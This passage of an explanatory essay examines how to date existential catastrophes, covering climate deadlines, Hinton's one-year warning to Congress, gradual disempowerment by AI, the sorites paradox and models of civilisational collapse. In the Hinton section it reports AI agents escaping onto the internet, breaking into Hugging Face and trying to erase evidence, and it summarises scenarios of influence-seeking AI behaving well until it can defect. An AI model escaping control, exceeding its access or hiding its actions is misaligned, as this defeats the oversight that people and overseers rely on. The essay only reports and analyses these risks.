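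Passing one of these deadlines would not be an existential catastrophe either. The limits of 1.5 °C and 2 °C are political targets, and humanity could miss both and still avoid 2.5 °C. Finding the point of no return for an existential catastrophe would require an estimate of how much warming would cause one, and there is far less agreement about that.

Climate researchers disagree about whether deadlines are helpful. Dijkstra, who co-wrote the study, hoped that "'having a deadline' may stimulate the sense of urgency" among politicians, according to the European Geosciences Union's press release, *Deadline for climate action*. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) criticise the related term "tipping point", which means a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly or keeps changing by itself, not a deadline for action.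 They argue that the term oversimplifies how natural and human systems behave, and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for deciding what to do. A deadline stated as a single year, without the group, means and probability it refers to, is open to much the same criticism.

### A year for Congress

On 16 September 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton attended a closed meeting at the US Capitol, Fourlis reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) for the Greek edition of HuffPost. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

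The remark was a short answer to a question, and it would be unfair to expect a calculation. But newspapers around the world reported it as a deadline, so we should ask what conditions would make it true.

It is even unclear who has the deadline. The question was about lawmakers, which in context means the US Congress, but Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* says that "humans" have a year to control AI. Humanity might still be able to act long after Congress had missed its chance, because AI companies could stop training new models without waiting for a law, and other governments could act too. On the other hand, a law that binds only American companies might not be enough even if Congress passed it tomorrow.

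Hinton did not say what means he had in mind, beyond telling reporters that "we need to slow down". Mint describes two proposals before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the creation and use of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to halt advanced AI development until there are safety rules.

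These proposals would have different deadlines. A kill switch is useful only if developers install it before they have a system that can get round it. Mint and NDTV Profit connect Hinton's warning to a recent incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit adds that the agents tried to erase the evidence. If agents can already do that, the deadline for a reliable switch might be close. A ban on superintelligence could in principle come at any time before someone builds it, but inspectors would need time to learn how to enforce the ban.

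Hinton's reasoning suggests how he might have arrived at a one-year deadline. He said that AI is now designing better AI, and that many researchers expect superintelligence in "only a few years". If it were three years away, and a law took two years to pass and put into practice, Congress would have to start within one. But he did not give these numbers, and each is disputable. If superintelligence were ten years away, Congress would have eight years to start. If it were three years away but the law also took three years, Congress would have to start now.

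He did not give a probability either. "A year" might mean that after September 2027 no law could make much difference, or that by then a good law would reduce the risk only from, say, 20% to 15%. In the second case, the law would still be well worth passing.

The claim will also be hard to check when the year is over. If Congress has done nothing by the end of 2027 and life continues as normal, that will not show Hinton was wrong, because a point of no return may pass years before the disaster. If he had said that a ban passed by September 2027 would give a 90% chance of avoiding a loss of control, and that no later law would, people could at least argue about whether this was plausible. His actual remark is a reasonable expression of alarm from someone who knows the field well, but people with different groups, means and probabilities in mind could all agree with it.

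### Years 60, 90 and 150

The criterion gives several dates in the timeline, depending on how we specify it. We assume that nobody else would have built the surveillance technology if the engineers had refused, and that until year 90, the best plan available to the dictatorship's opponents would have given humanity a 95% chance of a free future.

| Group | Means | Required chance of a free future | Point of no return |
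|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Refusing to build the technology | 99% | Year 60 |
| Opponents | Resisting the takeover | 90% | Year 90 |
| Opponents | Resisting the takeover | 50% | Year 100 |
| Resisters | Overthrowing the regime | 1% | Year 150 |

The answer of year 100 shows why we need to compare V with doing nothing. Between years 90 and 100, the chance of a free future is 50.5%, just above the required 50%. But that chance depends on luck alone, because the opponents can no longer change it. Their influence ends in year 90, whatever probability we require.

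The rulers could in principle give up power at any time, so for them the date would be shortly before the eruption in year 3000. But few people would conclude that the catastrophe was still to come in year 2000.

Year 90 is the most important date for anyone who wants to prevent the takeover, and a campaign that takes years to work has to begin well before it. But it is doubtful that humanity's potential is destroyed in that year. The expected value of the future falls by 44%, and if the takeover later fails, people will remember year 90 as a narrow escape.

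This matters for Ord's forecasting rule. Suppose the dictatorship can arise only if its opponents first pass their point of no return by losing the means to resist. After year 60, the chance of a dictatorship is 10%, or 50% if the opponents pass that point, so in year 61 the chance that they will pass it is 20%. A forecaster in year 61 estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe by year 95. If she dates the catastrophe to the takeover, her answer is 0%. If she counts every case in which the opponents pass their point of no return, it is 20%. If she counts only the cases in which the dictatorship follows, it is 10%.

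The 10% answer seems closest to what Ord intends, because he is estimating the chance that humanity loses its potential, not the chance that it comes to depend on luck. But nobody could tell in year 95 whether the forecast had come true, because they wouldn't learn until year 100 whether a catastrophe had "happened" in year 90.

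## Gradual losses and vague dates

Each loss in the invented timeline happens in a particular year. A real loss might be spread over decades, with no year that stands out. It would then be unclear when the existential catastrophe happened, or whether there was one, since we usually think of a catastrophe as an event.

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in sum (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). A Convergence Analysis post argues that humanity could also lose its potential slowly, though discussions of existential risk tend to focus on events with fairly clear start and end points, such as a nuclear war. An *accumulative catastrophe* is an existential catastrophe made up of many smaller losses, with no single decisive event. Most of the detailed examples of this concern AI.

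### How AI could cause a gradual loss

Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risks, such as a superintelligent system abruptly taking over, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nations that no longer trust each other drift into war.

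*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event, but ending when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In the story above, the critical event is the cyberattack. Although the day of the attack is the obvious date, the attack is a lot like the volcano in Example A. Suppose society has become so fragile that a modest shock would destroy it, and there is a 20% chance of such a shock each year. If nothing makes society more resilient, the chance of collapse within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%, so most of the expected value is lost before the attack. If society was instead likely to recover within a year or two, the day of the attack is a better date.

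Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with a slow loss that needs no triggering event. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and worse at pursuing what people want, such as safety. A police force that relies on it might hide its failures and suppress complaints. People notice and fix such problems for a while, but the systems eventually become too complicated for anyone to understand, and human reasoning has less and less influence on where society is going. Meanwhile, many people get richer, and people can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

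That is a claim about when people would agree, but humanity could lose its future on a definite date without any such agreement. The second half of Christiano's post comes closer to giving a date. AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as this benefits them, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. A war or a natural disaster might then set off the failure. It could also happen quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders would then discover that they had lost control, but they may have lost it years earlier.

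*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, much as governments that live on oil revenue can give less attention to their citizens. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. Businesses that profit from AI can also use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

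Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. They think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of potential, so the catastrophe could be complete while people are still comfortable. They don't specify where the key thresholds are. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose forecast they quote, dates the loss of control separately from extinction. He gives a 40% chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

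The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general mechanism, in which a threat weakens its victim's ability to respond to it. HIV destroys the immune system that should fight it, and a criminal gang bribes the police who should arrest its members. According to the essay, the victim can no longer recover without outside help after a critical threshold, which typically comes well before the victim is at its weakest.

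To use invented numbers, suppose a city's ability to fight crime starts at 100 and shrinks by 5% a year, while the ability it would need to defeat the gang starts at 25 and grows by 5% a year. The city falls short after about 14 years, when it still has nearly half its original ability. Both quantities change smoothly, but they cross at a definite time, so a gradual loss can have a sharp point of no return.

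The essay adds that we usually can't pinpoint this threshold in practice, and that a single spiral can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, people might first lose the ability to contain the disease, then any chance of regaining their former prosperity, and finally any chance of survival. The threshold can also move. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer realistically rebuild the human expertise they have lost. Where this threshold lies depends partly on how fast AI improves, because better AI makes it harder to justify the cost of training people.

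### Would people let it happen gradually?

Some critics doubt that a loss of control would be this smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to resistance, because their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse but none that hold the process back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects larger conflicts as AI spreads, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost theirs. He accepts that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt or revolution.

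If he is right, a gradual loss might have a fairly clear date. Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and permanently determine a society's path. Historians might then date the loss to the year when the last serious revolt failed, even though people had been losing influence for decades.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects on different grounds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with the help of AI. It also argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the people who own and control them will keep their power. The likely result is then a small ruling group rather than the disempowerment of everyone. That would be much closer to the dictatorship in the timeline, and we could look for the date when the group's power became permanent.

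*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a follow-up to *Gradual Disempowerment* by one of its co-authors, answers a common version of this optimism. When told that automation could take away most people's economic power, people often reply that the state will redistribute the money. But this doesn't explain why the state would go on serving people it no longer needs. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome, even if AI systems obey their users. Having time to respond helps only if people keep enough power to act.

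### Losing 2% a year

To see what a gradual loss does to the definitions, suppose there is no dictator in the timeline. Instead, from year 60 onwards, humanity loses 2% of its remaining expected value every year. After n years, the expected value is

E(n) = 100 × 0.98ⁿ

No single year's loss comes anywhere near a loss threshold (α) of 50%. But half the expected value is gone after about 35 years of losses, in year 95, and 90% is gone after about 114 years, in year 174. If only a loss within a single year can count as an existential catastrophe, humanity loses nearly all its expected value without one.

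Greaves's Definition 4.4 avoids this result by measuring the loss over an interval. With α at 50%, a catastrophe occurs between years 60 and 95, but also between years 61 and 96, and in every other 35-year window. The definition correctly implies that something terrible is happening, but it doesn't identify any one window as *the* catastrophe. Choosing the shortest window doesn't help, because these windows are all the same length.

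We could instead compare every loss with the expected value in year 60. The table shows the difference.

| Window | Expected value at start | Expected value at end | Loss, as share of value at start of window | Loss, as share of value in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 60–95 | 100 | 49.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Years 95–130 | 49.3 | 24.3 | 51% | 25% |
| Years 130–165 | 24.3 | 12.0 | 51% | 12% |
| Years 165–200 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 51% | 6% |

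Now only one 35-year window qualifies, from year 60 to year 95. Even the window from year 61 to year 96 narrowly fails, with a loss of 49.7 points.

But this method needs a starting year. Year 60 is a natural choice here because the decline begins then, but a decline that had always been going on would have no such year. If we measured from the present, as Kokotajlo does for the loss of influence over AI, someone in year 80 would date the loss to year 115 rather than year 95. With a fixed starting value, even extinction might not count, since by year 100 only 44.6 points are left to lose.

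Expected value already includes any loss that is certain to come. If it was certain in year 60 that the decline would continue until almost nothing was left, expected value was already close to zero in year 60, and the whole loss dates to that year. If expected value fell by only 2%, there must have been some chance of a better outcome.

Suppose that each year there is a 90% chance that humanity's prospects get 2% worse and a 10% chance that they get 18% better. On average they stay the same, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 1.18 = 1. The chance of 35 bad years in a row is then only 2.5%. If prospects instead have a 1% chance each year of almost tripling, perhaps because governments agree on a treaty, and otherwise get 2% worse, the chance of 35 bad years in a row is 70%. A steady decline is therefore possible, but only if every year people could realistically have hoped for something better.

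This matters for the AI scenarios because human influence and expected value need not fall at the same time. If competition makes the outcome described by Kulveit and colleagues almost certain from early on, expected value falls sharply while people still run nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that choices made in the near term may put us on "a track that inevitably leads to this outcome". If Jedlička is right that people would fight back, much of the expected value lasts longer, then probably drops each time a revolt fails.

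### The sorites paradox

Even if we know the expected value in every year, it is hard to say in which year humanity's potential was destroyed. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which is named after the Greek word for a heap and usually attributed to the fourth-century BC philosopher Eubulides. A single grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to make it one. Together, these claims imply that a million grains are not a heap either.

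The same argument applies to the 2% example:

1. In year 60, humanity's potential has not been destroyed.
2. If it has not been destroyed by one year, losing another 2% of what remains does not destroy it by the next.
3. So it has not been destroyed by year 400.

But by year 400, only about a thousandth of the original expected value is left. We can also run the argument backwards. If humanity's potential is gone in year 400, it was presumably gone in year 399, when the expected value was only about 2% higher, and so on back to year 60, when nothing had been lost.

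Choosing a value for α blocks the argument. With α at 50%, measured from year 60, the second premise is false in year 94, because one more year takes the loss past the threshold. But Greaves considers both 50% and 90% reasonable, and these values give dates of year 95 and year 174. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the 79 years between those dates.

On the *epistemic* view, which Timothy Williamson defends, there is a sharp line, but nobody can know where it is. How people use a word determines exactly what it applies to, but in too complicated a way for us to work out. So humanity's potential was destroyed in a particular year, perhaps year 121, and the second premise is false in the year before it. But if people had used the word "destroyed" slightly differently, the line would have been in a different year, so anyone who named the right year would have been right only by luck.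 Many people find it hard to believe that our rather careless use of words could be enough to fix such an exact line.

On another view, there is no fact of the matter in borderline cases. In *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine developed, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose we accept any threshold from 50% to 90%. The claim that humanity's potential has been destroyed is then false in year 94 and true in year 174. In year 120, it is true on some thresholds and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

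This description of the example is attractive, but it has an odd consequence. Because every acceptable threshold picks out some year, it is true that humanity's potential was destroyed in some year, even though this is not true of any particular year. It is also unclear why the acceptable thresholds should start at exactly 50%, so the edges of the borderline zone seem vague too.

A third approach allows truth to come in degrees. Suppose the claim "humanity's potential has been destroyed" is false until half the expected value has gone, fully true once 90% has gone, and increasingly true at an even rate in between. By year 120, humanity has lost about 70%, so the claim is about half true. Each step in the argument from year 60 to year 400 is then almost fully true, but the small shortfalls add up. This approach fits the feeling that the potential is slipping away. However, it is hard to see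 what could make the claim exactly 0.51 true rather than 0.48. Under the usual rules for combining degrees of truth, "the potential has been destroyed and it has not" also comes out about half true, although it looks like a contradiction.

These theories differ on whether there is a year to find, but none offers a way to find it. Someone who needs a date for year 120's history books, or for a forecast, has to choose a threshold and state it.

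### Vagueness and ignorance

A vague date is different from an unknown one. In Secret Lock-in, the regime becomes permanent on a definite day, but the public doesn't know this. In the 2% example, someone in year 120 could know that exactly 29.8 points of expected value remain and still be unsure whether to call that a catastrophe. More evidence would help the public in Secret Lock-in, but not this person. Even on the epistemic view, which treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance, no research could remove that ignorance.

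Gradual loss of control to AI could involve both problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control over military systems until they have given up their authority, which is a problem of ignorance. It also calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment. Measurements could reduce the ignorance, but even perfect ones would not settle how much lost influence is too much. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

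Some dates may seem vague only because we don't know enough. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who depend on AI and lose their own skills. The model predicts a critical level of AI capability at which human skill drops abruptly and then recovers only very slowly. If that is right, there is a real threshold to discover. But the evidence so far supports only the rates at which skills decay, and the paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis. If skills fade at a steady rate instead, there may be no such threshold.

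A degree of loss is easy to confuse with a probability of loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1 and treats the probability of losing it permanently as a separate quantity. A score of 0.5 might describe a stable world in which people certainly share power with machines, whereas a 50% chance of permanent disempowerment means that people could soon have all the power or none.

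Expected value counts drastic and moderate losses together. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that he doesn't necessarily distinguish sharply between them and often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that a failure to align AI with human goals makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. An expected loss of 15% could mean a 15% chance of losing everything or a certain loss of 15%. Only the first involves a risk of existential catastrophe.

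### The shrinking universe

Humanity is already losing potential continuously, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord puts the loss at one part in five billion a year, so a century's delay loses about one part in 50 million. A 1% risk of extinction would reduce expected value 500,000 times as much.

At a constant percentage rate of loss, half of the reachable universe would be out of reach in about 3.5 billion years. If humanity's potential is proportional to the number of galaxies it can reach, that potential would halve every 3.5 billion years, just as it halves every 35 years in the 2% example. But few people would call the gradual loss of galaxies an existential catastrophe.

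Part of the explanation is that the loss is slow. The loss is also entirely predictable, so expected value has included it all along and doesn't fall as each galaxy moves out of reach. The best possible future does get worse, but no choice of ours could have kept every galaxy within reach. The eventual heat death of the universe is similar. If humanity had been about to settle distant galaxies and permanently lost the ability to do so, expected value would fall, but the cause would be whatever had stopped people from leaving.

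### Ways to report a vague date

The simplest way to report a gradual loss is as an interval. In the 2% example, humanity has lost 10% of its expected value by year 66 and 90% by year 174, so we could say it lost its potential between those years. This is more honest than naming a single year, but readers could mistake it for a confidence interval and assume the catastrophe happened on some unknown day in between. We therefore have to state that the loss itself lasted 108 years.

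Another option is a half-loss date, the point at which half of the starting potential has been lost. It is easy to compare across scenarios, but it depends on the starting value. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that governments, economies and cultures are fairly well aligned with human interests today. If people have already lost much of their influence, a half-loss date measured from now would leave out the earlier part of the decline.

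A single date also doesn't show how quickly the loss happened. The table compares the 2% example with the original timeline, counting losses from 100 in both.

| | 10% lost | Half lost | 90% lost | Expected value left after year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | Year 90 | Year 100 | Year 100 | 1 |
| Loss of 2% a year | Year 66 | Year 95 | Year 174 | 44.6 |

The half-loss date is only five years earlier in the gradual case. But after year 100, people in that case still have almost 45 times as much to save.

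A curve that shows the expected value in every year avoids this problem, and anyone can read an interval or a half-loss date from it using their own threshold. It also shows people in year 95 how much is still worth protecting, whereas a half-loss date might suggest that they are too late. But someone has to estimate the expected value for every year, and even one such estimate is very uncertain. Yearly figures for AI's share of the economy would be much easier to collect, but they would show human influence rather than expected value, and that influence could still be high after most of the expected value had been lost.

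## Repeated collapse and recovery

In the example of a steady 2% loss, humanity's prospects only get worse. If civilisation instead collapses and recovers several times before it becomes secure or dies out, expected value both rises and falls, and it is harder to say which collapse, if any, destroyed humanity's potential.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) treats "recurrent collapse" as one of four broad kinds of future. The others are extinction, a permanent plateau, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. Every collapse so far has been local, and other advanced societies carried on where the failed ones left off. A nuclear war might bring down civilisation everywhere. If nobody could rebuild it, Bostrom would call this an existential disaster, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive and never recover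 from. If they do recover, the new civilisation might last or might also collapse.

An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, since otherwise one would eventually escape the cycle, but not strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom calls this a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". He expects any such cycle to end eventually, in extinction, a lasting civilisation or a posthuman condition. If each round has a 63% chance of leading to another, for example, the chance of ten more rounds is only 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

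Bostrom's 2013 classification lists recurrent collapse among the existential catastrophes, as a form of "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. An endless cycle of collapse has no obvious date, because people recover from every collapse and only the cycle as a whole is permanent.

### Degrees of setback

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) is the first in a series of forum posts on disasters short of extinction. Arepo argues that the classic concept of existential risk is too reductive because it sorts events into two categories, when the important question is how much each one lowers the chance of a very good future.

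Arepo particularly criticises the word "unrecoverable". If it means that recovery is improbable, we have to say how improbable, and on some pessimistic assumptions humanity is already in an unrecoverable state. "Recovery" is also unclear. Some writers use it to mean the return of industry, others a return to today's technology, and others a space programme that could settle other worlds. These stages could be thousands of years apart. Arepo would rather ask whether civilisation would ever reach other stars, since people who had regained today's technology could easily lose it again.

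On this view, most unrecoverable dystopias are a form of early extinction. A regime that keeps everyone on Earth does most of its damage by leaving them there until something kills them. In the invented timeline, most of the loss would then be the extinction in year 3000, but the chance of avoiding that extinction would still have dropped sharply in year 100.

The series replaces the single category with a hierarchy. The top category, "longtermist regress", is any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future and could include a pandemic or an economic crisis. A "contraction" is an event that noticeably lowers the number of people we expect will ever live. A "milestone catastrophe" is a contraction that takes civilisation back past an essential stage of its development, such as industry.

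None of these definitions includes a rule for dates, but some of the events are easier to date than others. People can tell roughly when they lost the ability to run an industrial economy, even if they don't know whether their descendants will regain it. A contraction is harder to date because its definition refers to what we expect. Taken literally, that definition would date the loss in Secret Lock-in to when the public discovers it.

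Arepo also points out that common definitions of a *global* catastrophe set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage but are vague about time. Many past disasters large enough to qualify took years or decades. The models in the series have a similar limitation. If the survivors of a nuclear war fire the remaining missiles years later, the models treat both attacks as one catastrophe.

### Modelling the rise and fall of civilisations

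Arepo's models are Markov chains, which consist of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. These are the main states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preindustrial | Technology from before the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Industry, but no technology that could bring down civilisation |
| Time of perils | Technology that could bring down civilisation or kill everyone, and no more than one self-sustaining settlement |
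| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements, far enough apart for one to survive some disasters that destroy the other |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems |
| Extinction | No surviving descendants |

Humanity is now in the time of perils. From here it can move forward, die out, or fall back to an earlier state and start again. In the models, an interstellar civilisation counts as secure, partly because any technology able to destroy one would probably have destroyed humanity before it spread to other stars.

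In the simplest model, every civilisation has the same chances as the one before. A second model lets the chances depend on how many collapses have already happened. A third also divides the time of perils into years of progress, so that it can include small setbacks. Suppose there is a 0.2% risk of collapse each year, and a depression delays progress by ten years. This adds about two percentage points to the chance of a collapse before humanity settles other planets. If a collapse would lower the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4%. That loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, but an event of this size could deserve as much attention as extinction if it is much more likely.

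Arepo later built two calculators that turn a user's guesses about these chances into a probability of becoming interstellar. The simple one averages over all future civilisations, while the full one can model the first restart alone. The table gives some early results, including one based on figures from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters.

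| Estimate | Chance of success now | Share lost by falling to a preindustrial state | Share lost by falling to an industrial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator | 52% | 56% | 48% |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 44% | 35% |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger's figures | 62% | 27% | 9% |

With a threshold of 50%, only one of these eight falls is an existential catastrophe. The estimates rest on guesses, and Arepo warns against taking any of them too seriously, but they illustrate the complaint about categories. In the first row, losing industry altogether would be an existential catastrophe and falling back to early industry would not, although the second loss is nearly as large.

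They also bear on the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first disaster. If killing 99% of people returned the survivors to a preindustrial state, the first row would imply the opposite, because most of the long-term value would be lost when the first 99% died. The other three rows support Parfit's claim.

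### Why each restart may be harder

The second model's main assumption is that every civilisation uses up the most accessible resources. At the first restart, there would probably be much less coal and oil within easy reach than there was during the original industrial revolution. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about how survivors could rebuild civilisation, thinks industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best. The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic, putting the chance of recovery at 95% or greater with today's natural resources and a little under 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

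Later civilisations could also run short of phosphorus, which crops need. At the current rate of use, the known supply might last between 260 and 1,390 years. Arepo roughly estimates that this is enough for 2 to 14 more civilisations, if each uses it as fast as ours for a century or two. Much of the phosphorus we use ends up in lakes and oceans, where it is very hard to recover.

Scarcity could also lengthen each time of perils, because people with less energy and fewer materials would take longer to settle other planets. With a 0.2% risk of collapse each year, a civilisation that needs 100 years to settle them has an 18% chance of collapsing first, and one that needs 300 years has a 45% chance.

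Some effects would instead improve a later civilisation's prospects. Survivors could copy the machines that the last civilisation left behind and reuse the metal in its buildings. They might be more cautious about weapons. A longer gap between civilisations could also help, since after 10,000 years forests would have regrown and much of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. The first restart might therefore have better prospects than we do, though Arepo still expects prospects to decline over many restarts.

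If resources are the main constraint, the number of attempts matters more than the time available for them. A nuclear war that burned cities and factories would then be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left them intact. If restarting stays almost as easy each time, and each attempt has only a small chance of success, lasting damage matters more. Suppose each civilisation has a 1% chance of reaching security and otherwise collapses, and people recover from 99.5% of collapses. The chance of eventual success is about 67%. A permanent pollutant that lowered each civilisation's chance from 1% to 0.8% would lower the chance of eventual success to about 62%, a drop of 5 percentage points. With only one attempt, the drop would be 0.2 points.

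### A model with four attempts

This model is much simpler than Arepo's, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Each civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching permanent security and otherwise collapses. The chance of recovery is 90% after the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after the fourth. Permanent security is worth 100, and anything short of it is worth 0.

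If S(k) is the chance of eventual success while the kth civilisation is standing, and r(k) is the chance of recovery if it collapses, then

S(k) = 0.3 + 0.7 × r(k) × S(k+1)

We work backwards from the fourth civilisation, which has no successors, so S(4) is 0.3. For the third, S(3) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.363. Two more steps give 0.452 for S(2) and 0.585 for S(1).

| Collapse | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss | Expected value if people recover |
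|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.5 | 40.7 | 30% | 45.2 |
| Second | 45.2 | 21.8 | 52% | 36.3 |
| Third | 36.3 | 9.0 | 75% | 30.0 |
| Fourth | 30.0 | 0 | 100% | No recovery |

With a threshold of 50%, the second, third and fourth collapses are all existential catastrophes. With a threshold of 90%, only the fourth is. The collapses might look exactly alike to the people who live through them, but fewer chances remain after each one.

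Expected value rises with each recovery, but never to its level before the collapse. The first recovery adds only 11%, because people were already likely to recover. The third recovery more than triples the remaining expected value, so it is an existential eucatastrophe by Greaves's standard, even though it leaves humanity with about half its original expected value.

In this model, it makes little difference whether we measure each loss against the value just before the collapse or against the original 58.5. Measured against 58.5, expected value is down 30% after the first collapse, 63% after the second and 85% after the third. Thresholds of 50% and 90% identify the same collapses as before, but a threshold of 80% dates the first catastrophe to the third collapse if we measure from the original value, and to the fourth if we measure from the value just before each collapse.

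### When recovery never comes

After the first collapse, expected value is 40.7, but people can still fail to recover. If it turns out that nobody will ever rebuild, this remaining value is lost, which is an existential catastrophe on any threshold.

With a threshold of 90%, humanity fails in 41.5% of all possible histories in the model. People never recover from the first collapse in 7% of histories, from the second in 17.6%, and from the third in 13%. Only 3.9% of histories reach the fourth collapse. So in more than nine out of ten failures, the existential catastrophe is the loss of any chance of recovering from a collapse, rather than the collapse itself.

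With a threshold of 50%, about 51% of histories contain an existential catastrophe, while 41.5% end in failure. The extra histories are those in which humanity survives a second collapse and eventually succeeds. A forecaster who uses this threshold should therefore assign a higher probability to existential catastrophe than to final failure.

The contrast is even clearer if the chance of recovery is always 90%. The chance of success is then the same for every civilisation:

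S = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

Each collapse lowers expected value from 81 to 73, a loss of only 10%, and each recovery restores it to 81. After ten collapses and ten recoveries, humanity's prospects are as good as they were at the beginning. There is still a 19% chance of final failure, which happens when people don't recover from a collapse. That collapse immediately lowers expected value by 10%, like the others, and the remaining 90% is lost during the wait for a recovery that doesn't happen.

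It is hard to date a failure to recover from a collapse. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of recovering and, if it does, is equally likely to recover in any year of the next thousand. After 500 years without a recovery, the chance that one is still to come is 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%. After 900 years it is 47%. The expected value that remained after the collapse takes about 909 years to fall by half, and the other half is lost in the last 91.

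This assumes that chance really decides, century by century, whether people recover. The 10% might instead reflect ignorance. Perhaps recovery is certain if enough coal is left to restart industry and impossible otherwise, and the survivors don't know which is true. If there isn't enough, humanity lost its long-term potential on the day of the collapse, and the centuries without recovery only reveal that loss, as the discovery does in Secret Lock-in.

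Even human extinction might not be final, because another intelligent species could evolve after us, as a reader of Arepo's series argued. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out. The reader doubled this to 132 million years to allow for luck, assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years, and estimated a chance of about e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05% that no such species would appear. On that estimate, human extinction would hardly reduce expected value if the new species' future would be as good as ours.

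Arepo replied that high intelligence might have been an evolutionary accident, that a new species might not share our values, and that it would have only the easily mined uranium we left. The Earth may also be habitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. Putting those figures into the reader's formula raises the chance of no successor to between 2% and 47%. At 47%, expected value would fall by nearly half when humans died out, and the rest would be lost over the next 100 million years if nothing replaced them.

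### A cycle with no way out

Suppose now that no civilisation ever had any chance of reaching security, perhaps because the Earth contains too little of some essential metal. Civilisations rise and fall for a million years, until a final collapse kills everyone.

If life within the cycle is worth nothing, expected value is zero throughout. It never falls, so on an expected-value definition there is no existential catastrophe. The best possible future was never worth anything either. Humanity never had the potential it seems to have lost, just as someone who buys a forged lottery ticket doesn't lose her chance of winning on the day of the draw, because she never had one.

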